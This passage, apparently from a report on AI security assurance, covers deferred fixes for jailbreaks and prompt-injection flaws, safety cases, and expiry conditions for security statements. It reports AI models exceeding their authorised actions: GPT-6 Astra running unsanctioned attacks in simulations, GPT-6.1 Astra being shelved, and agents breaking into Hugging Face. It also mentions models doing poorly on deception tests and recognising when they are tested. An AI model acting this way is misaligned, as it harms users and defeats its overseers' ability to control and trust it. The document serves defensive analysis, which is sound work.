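| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 | Active | 16 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | Active | 28 May 2027 |
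| Claude Fable 5 | at least 11 | Active | 9 June 2027 |

Supporters of deferral can point out that the count fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by as much as 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. If better safeguards explain the drop, waiting for the next version fixed issues, and probably more than Anthropic could have fixed by blocking jailbreaks one at a time.

Critics can cite the same table. The 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were already in 0DIN's catalogue when Opus 4.8 was released, and all three models were still on sale in November. Some customers were therefore using a model with 130 known jailbreaks months after a much more resistant one was available. In July, requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked went to Opus 4.8, so some weaknesses in the older model could also affect people who chose the newer one.

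The counts need some caution. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. The Fable 5 test ended early when Anthropic suspended the model, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also sells a product for this kind of testing. A jailbreak in its catalogue is not necessarily one that Anthropic knew about or considered serious.

Anthropic has reasons to keep old models available, since customers may have built products around them and researchers need them for comparisons. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, but the June suspension shows that it can act much faster. It can also repair old models without retiring them by making changes outside the weights, such as adding a new classifier.

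Other companies can keep offering an old version of a model after its developer retires it. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models. A developer that promises to withdraw a flawed model therefore needs to say whether the promise covers copies that its partners run.

### "Expected behaviour"

A developer can also avoid a deadline by deciding that the behaviour reported is not a flaw. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported a weakness in the official software kits for the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to tools. Products built with the kits could run an attacker's commands. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and left it to the products' developers to check what they passed to the kits.

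This position has some merit. Software designed to start other programs has to run commands, and developers who let strangers choose those commands have made their own mistake. But when many developers use the same kit, a safer default could prevent the mistake in all their applications at once. If the kit's maker leaves the protection to developers, some will not know they have to add it.

A flaw that a developer rules out of scope can persist in a later product. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope, then said a few days later that this had been an error. In January 2026, it launched Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a version of the same attack still worked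 in Cowork. The product was meant for non-programmers, who were less likely to recognise the danger.

Google handled a similar problem more openly when it launched Antigravity, a tool for writing software with AI agents, in November 2025. It published a list of known issues, acknowledging that hidden instructions could lead the agent to leak data. Users could read the list before giving the agent access to their files, though publishing it did not fix the flaw.

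Whether behaviour is "expected" should depend on what a reasonable user expects as well as what the engineers intended. A company that rejects a report because the behaviour is "expected" can still record the behaviour, explain who has to guard against it, and reconsider when it puts the same component into a product for different users.

### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had instead shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

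Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a known problem, which a promise to fix it later would not have done. It was also easier than withdrawing an existing product, because nobody had built anything on the new model and OpenAI could continue selling GPT-6 Astra.

That alternative also had the problem, since UK AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations when its classifiers were off. Holding back a new version helps only if the version that stays in use is safer or better protected.

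The case also differs from a jailbreak or prompt injection because the model could exceed its authority without an outsider tricking it. In both cases, though, a developer with evidence of unwanted behaviour must decide whether to release the system and expose users to that behaviour before a fix is ready.

### How delays grow

The longer a flaw stays open, the more chances attackers have to find it. Suppose the chance that someone finds and uses it is 2% in any given week. The chance that this happens within n weeks is

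1 − 0.98^n

The cumulative risk is 22% after 12 weeks, 38% after 24 and 65% after a year. Delaying the repair from one quarterly release to the next therefore adds a good deal of risk, even if nothing about the flaw changes. The weekly chance may also rise when attackers get a better model, or when repairing the flaw in a new version draws attention to it in the old one.

A developer that has published a model's weights can't reliably end exposure to a known flaw. It can publish corrected weights, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded or the modified models they have made from them, so attackers can keep using a flawed version. The developer therefore has to decide before release which flaws it is willing to leave in circulation permanently.

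Competition encourages developers to put off fixes because postponing a launch loses the developer sales straight away, while a deferred flaw may hurt somebody else months later. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. These conditions are useful, but if several companies had such a clause, one company's poorly protected release could give the others a reason to relax their safeguards too.

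Outsiders often can't see how long a known flaw has gone unfixed. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to publish information about a vulnerability once an update is available, but the early warnings about active attacks go to the authorities. The authorities may not get a full timeline either, because the EU's new reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. They then have to rely on the company's own records to check whether it met the 24-hour deadline for the early warning.

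Companies also say little because precise statements carry legal risk. A company may prefer to publish no deadline for a fix, although customers would be better served by a deadline that it sometimes had to extend openly.

The hardest tendency to notice is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but each time the shuttle came back safely, they became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, some engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers went ahead.

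By then, the shuttle programme had completed 24 flights without losing a crew, and that record felt like much stronger evidence of safety than it was. If every flight had carried the same independent risk, the 95% limit for a search that found nothing would still have allowed a loss on about one flight in eight.

Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in December 2025, arguing that companies were coming to trust agents' unreliable outputs because nothing had gone badly wrong so far. A team could become complacent about deferred issues in the same way. It extends one deadline, sees no attack and extends the next with less discussion. After a few releases, staff may regard the flaw as part of the product. An extension should therefore require new evidence, such as a fresh attempt to exploit the flaw, not just the absence of complaints.

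### A register entry

Deferring a repair is acceptable only if somebody is responsible for it, the repair has a deadline, and users have enough protection in the meantime. The developer also has to decide in advance what would make it withdraw the feature, and tell users what they need to know. Published plans for taking AI systems offline are rare. Scott reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their plans for a model that turns against its developer, and that OpenAI scored highest, with three out of five. Those plans deal with a more extreme problem, but a developer without such a plan may also be slow to switch off a product with an ordinary flaw.

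For the email assistant, a complete entry in the developer's register might look like this. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issue | Instructions hidden in an incoming message can make the assistant try to forward private mail to a stranger |
| Evidence | The attempt got as far as a draft in 12 of 400 tests on 11 January 2027 |
| Severity | High: 7.5 under CVSS 3.1, scored without the interim protection |
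| Versions affected | 2.2 and 2.3, both in use; no copies run outside the company |
| Reason for waiting | The first repair also blocked 9% of legitimate forwarding requests |
| Owner | Head of mail engineering; only the chief security officer can extend the deadline, once, by up to 30 days and after a new test |
| Deadline | 12 April 2027, in version 2.4 |
| Test of the repair | An outside team writes 1,000 new test messages; no more than one may succeed |
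| Interim protection | The mail software sends nothing until the user approves the exact text and recipient; staff test this every day |
| Trigger for withdrawal | One confirmed theft of mail, a failed daily test or a missed deadline; the engineer on duty then turns off sending in every version within four hours |
| Disclosure | Notice to customers and an entry on the public list of known issues on 15 January, without details of the attack; a fuller account 30 days after the repair |
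| Old versions | 2.2 and 2.3 shut down 30 days after version 2.4 passes its test |
| Risk after the repair | Other prompt injections may still work, so the approval step stays |

The deadline is for this particular weakness, since the company can't promise a date for solving prompt injection in general. A missed deadline also triggers withdrawal, because otherwise the company could extend the delay by doing nothing.

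Whether the company should delay fixing the flaw depends largely on the interim protection. If the mail software could not enforce the approval step, the company should fix the flaw before launch or release the assistant without the ability to send mail.

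## Writing an assurance that others can test

Suppose the maker of the email assistant has analysed its product, rated the flaws and set a date for the outstanding repair. It then tells customers: "Our security analysis found no critical vulnerabilities; remaining issues will be addressed in future iterations." This statement would be very hard to prove false. If a stranger stole a customer's mail the next day, the company could say that it had analysed a different version, that the flaw was not critical, or that it was one of the remaining issues.

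### Rewriting the sentence

The company should start by naming the version and the parts it analysed. Outside testers can then attack the same system, and customers can check whether the statement applies to the product they use. Customers who still have version 2.2 would see that a statement about version 2.3 does not cover their version.

The company should also describe the attackers it considered. If it considered only strangers who can send messages but can't log in, a theft by such a stranger counts against the statement, but a theft by a dishonest administrator does not. A customer worried about administrators then knows to ask for other tests.

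"Security analysis" could mean an afternoon's work or a year's. If the company states its methods, its tools and how many working days it spent, another team can repeat the search with the same resources and see whether it finds more vulnerabilities.

If an assurance uses the word "critical", readers need the severity scale and the name of whoever applied it, so that they can recalculate the scores. They also need the number of less serious findings. Minor findings show that the team was able to find flaws, and a team that found none may not have looked very hard.

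Anyone can check whether a promised repair arrived on time if the company gives a version number and a date, but not if it promises the repair in "future iterations". Readers can also ask an outside checker whether it agrees with the company's statement, but only if the company names the checker.

The finished text might read as follows. The company, the testing firm and the results are invented.

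> From 4 to 29 January 2027, we analysed version 2.3 of our email assistant as customers use it: the model, its standing instructions, the filter for incoming mail and the software that sends messages. We did not examine our model supplier's servers, or whether users can get harmful help from the assistant. We assumed an attacker who knows how the assistant works and can send the user messages, but cannot log in or change the software. Two of our engineers reviewed the code for 10 days, using GPT-6 Cyber, and we sent the assistant 400 messages containing hidden instructions. Four testers from Example Security then spent 10 days on attacks designed to defeat its defences. Under CVSS 3.1, we found no critical vulnerabilities, one high, three medium and six low. We scored complete attack routes as well as single flaws. Example Security scored the findings separately and rated one of our medium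 findings high (7.1, against our 6.5). We have repaired nine of the ten, and Example Security could not break the repairs with new attacks. The one we rated high is still open. In 12 of the 400 tests, hidden instructions made the assistant draft a message forwarding private mail to a stranger. The repair is due in version 2.4 by 12 April 2027, and if we miss that date we will turn off sending. We consider version 2.3 safe enough to use until then, because the mail software sends nothing until the user approves the exact text and recipient. We paid Example Security a fixed fee, and it has published its own summary. This statement lapses on 12 April 2027, or earlier if we change the system, give it new tools or access, or confirm a successful attack, or if a more capable attacking model appears and we do not repeat the analysis with it within 30 days.

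Readers can check nearly all of this, but "safe enough" is a judgement, and they can test it only if they see the reasoning behind it.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a certain property. If the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of an assurance case starts with a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

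A good case also records the doubts that could defeat it, called defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for improving such cases, recommends searching for defeaters systematically and documenting them and the answers to them. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a defeater may require adding a claim to the case, may require only new evidence, or may turn out not to apply.

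For the email assistant, the company first has to replace "safe enough" with something measurable. Suppose its top claim is that, until 12 April, fewer than one in 1,000 hostile messages will lead to stolen mail. It could support this with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the system that the company tested | Example Security compared the two configurations | A partner may run a different configuration |
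| The assistant seldom drafts what a stranger's hidden instructions request | 12 drafts in 400 tests | An attacker may improve the message until it nearly always works |
| The mail software never sends an unapproved message | Code review; all 12 drafts stayed unsent; daily tests | The tests may miss an unusual way of sending |
| Users reject almost all malicious drafts | None | Busy users may approve messages without reading them |

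Only 12 of the 400 tests reached the approval step, so the tests are weaker evidence for the third claim than they appear. By the formula for a search that found nothing, 12 tests alone cannot rule out a failure rate of 22%. The code review therefore matters more for this claim, and a mathematical proof would be better still.

The case is weakest at the fourth claim. If the mail software works perfectly, then

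theft rate = draft rate × approval rate

If the assistant drafts the malicious email 3% of the time, users must approve fewer than one in 30 drafts to keep thefts below one in 1,000 messages. The company could support a claim that they do by showing a harmless imitation to 90 users, provided none of them approved it. But if an attacker improves the message until the assistant drafts the email every time, users must approve fewer than one in 1,000 drafts, and the company would need to test about 3,000 users without any of them approving it.

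Writing out the case has shown that the company does not yet have the evidence to call version 2.3 safe enough. It could run the user test or block the assistant from writing to any address the user has never written to. The block would inconvenience some users but protect those who approve drafts without reading them.

### Templates for safeguards against misuse

Developers can structure their case using the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which has five steps and comes with a template of questions for them to answer. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, documents the evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

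In the first step, the developer rewrites a rule for users as a requirement for itself. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using it for cyber attacks". The developer also states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. A single successful attack can show that the developer has not met this requirement. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence, and that developers publish their final justification, with redactions if necessary. The template does not cover theft of the model.

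In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), a team that included UK AISI staff, show what a complete argument might look like. They imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer's main claim is that, with safeguards, the model does not raise the risk above a stated threshold.

To support the claim, the developer pays red-teamers to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. It then estimates the yearly risk:

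risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. To find the risk that the product adds, the developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk with no model.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers take longer. If evading them adds e days to a project that would otherwise take t days, then

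p_protected(t + e) = p_unprotected(t)

Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to reach a given chance of success with the unprotected model, and safeguards add 60 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the safeguards cut the share who reach that chance of success from 40% to 5%. This reduction measures protection better than a count of failed jailbreaks because it relates the red team's effort to what real attackers would do.

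The developer also promises to correct the system within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak, and with their example figures the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They describe the month as arbitrary and the risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also acknowledge that a month may be much too long for faster attacks. It would certainly be too long for the email assistant, since a stranger may need only one message to attack it.

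Several important parts of their case rest on expert judgement alone, including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the risk estimates err on the side of caution. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place relies on the developer's own commitments and the view that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's contractor gap shows why this evidence is insufficient, because the company itself had switched off the classifiers.

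A developer whose model is too weak to help attackers can make a simpler argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this argument to hacking. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent them and shows that the model cannot do the tasks. UK AISI suggests focusing on the easiest harmful actions, since a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. OpenAI cannot make this argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, so it has to show that the model's safeguards work.

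### OpenAI's requirement

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

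The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should attack their own test environments, check training tasks for ways to cheat, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they would stop. This matters for any safety case based on testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

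These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the release of models. OpenAI describes a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. It says these requirements slow its releases. However, it says only that its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review and oversee the decisions, so it is unclear how often they do.

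OpenAI is mainly trying to establish whether its models will misbehave and whether it can contain them. A customer worried about prompt injection would need a separate argument. Customers would also need to see the cases themselves, since guidelines for writing a case don't show whether a particular model meets them. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, says that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's September proposals would be enough, but thinks they would greatly improve on current practice if the company fully implemented them.

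### When the assurance expires

An assurance needs validity conditions, the stated circumstances that must continue to hold for it to remain true. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The company behind the email assistant could set these conditions:

| Event | How the company detects it | What it does |
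|---|---|---|
| A new model, filter, set of instructions or mail software | A program compares the running system with the tested one every hour | Withdraws the statement until it has repeated the relevant tests |
| A new tool, group of users or source of documents | Any change in permissions alerts the security team | Revises the threat model and tests the new route |
| A more capable attacking model | Staff try each major new model on an old version with known flaws | Repeats the full search if the new model finds more than the last one did |
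| A reported bypass | Customers, a bug bounty, public forums and the mail software's own alerts | Tries to reproduce it within a day and withdraws the statement if it works |

Published lists of triggers for retesting are similar. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR offers as an illustration, not a recommendation, requires light tests before a model gets new tools or before new teams get access to it. It requires a full reassessment before release and after any material change, and normally every six months for the developer's most capable models on the market. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds outside events, such as the release of new software for running AI agents or the discovery of new ways around safeguards.

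A company can easily overlook a more capable attacking model because its own system hasn't changed. For example, a statement based on searching the Linux kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone out of date once GPT-6 Cyber could exploit hundreds more flaws.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking each claim to live measurements, so that a bad reading prompts a review. For the email assistant, a rise in drafts addressed to strangers would cast doubt on the second claim in the case. Monitoring also has to be fast enough for its purpose. OpenAI designed its internal monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That would be soon enough to withdraw a statement, but far too late to prevent the theft of an email.

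Monitoring also can't detect a bypass that leaves no trace and that nobody reports. The statement therefore needs a fixed end date as well, so that it doesn't remain in force just because nobody has noticed a problem.

### Bias, paperwork and help for attackers

People who write an assurance case for their own system tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers can counter this confirmation bias but usually arrive late. One of its remedies is a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the email assistant, someone would argue that strangers can steal mail, and would probably start with the claim that has no evidence.

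Writers may not record their doubts unless someone requires it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature and frequently found papers that presented partial assurance cases without mentioning defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument). The engineers may have discussed their doubts privately, but readers could not know whether they had.

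Even a diligent writer cannot record a doubt that nobody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, and that advanced AI may produce outcomes nobody could have expected. A counter-case and an expiry date only slightly reduce this problem. The remaining uncertainty may be tolerable for an email assistant whose ability to send can be turned off within hours, but it is much harder to accept for a model that could do irreversible damage before anyone reacts.

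Assurance cases can also turn into paperwork. *Assurance 2.0* warns that excessive caution produces long cases full of evidence included "just in case", and can lead reviewers to reject good systems. The company could keep its case short by cutting any evidence that would not change a reader's confidence in a claim. A reviewer can easily see the empty cell in the table above, which has only four claims, but might miss the same gap in a 300-page document.

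The objection about attackers is partly right, because anyone who reads the rewritten statement learns that the assistant sometimes obeys hidden instructions and that the user's approval is the main protection. But capable attackers would probably discover both quickly, and customers need the information to protect themselves. The company can withhold the wording of successful attacks and show the full case only to its auditors, but it should publish the top claim, the number of open flaws and the deadlines.

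### Do safety cases improve decisions?

There is limited evidence that assurance cases improve decisions. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a study of safety professionals, cites earlier research that found assurance cases can help people from different disciplines work together, but that practitioners lacked suitable tools and experienced staff. Better collaboration may lead to better decisions, but it does not by itself show that decisions improved. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes applying its templates to a government system for evaluating tenders. This shows that people can use the templates, but it does not show that the government made better choices as a result.

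OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question either. According to thezvi's post, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of deception and of whether it stayed within its authority. Those results may have been enough to stop the release even if there was no safety case.

Researchers could test the method more directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence about some sound systems and one with several planted flaws. One group would get the evidence as ordinary reports, and the other as assurance cases with recorded doubts. If the second group found more of the flaws without wrongly rejecting more of the sound systems, developers would have a good reason to do the extra work of writing assurance cases.
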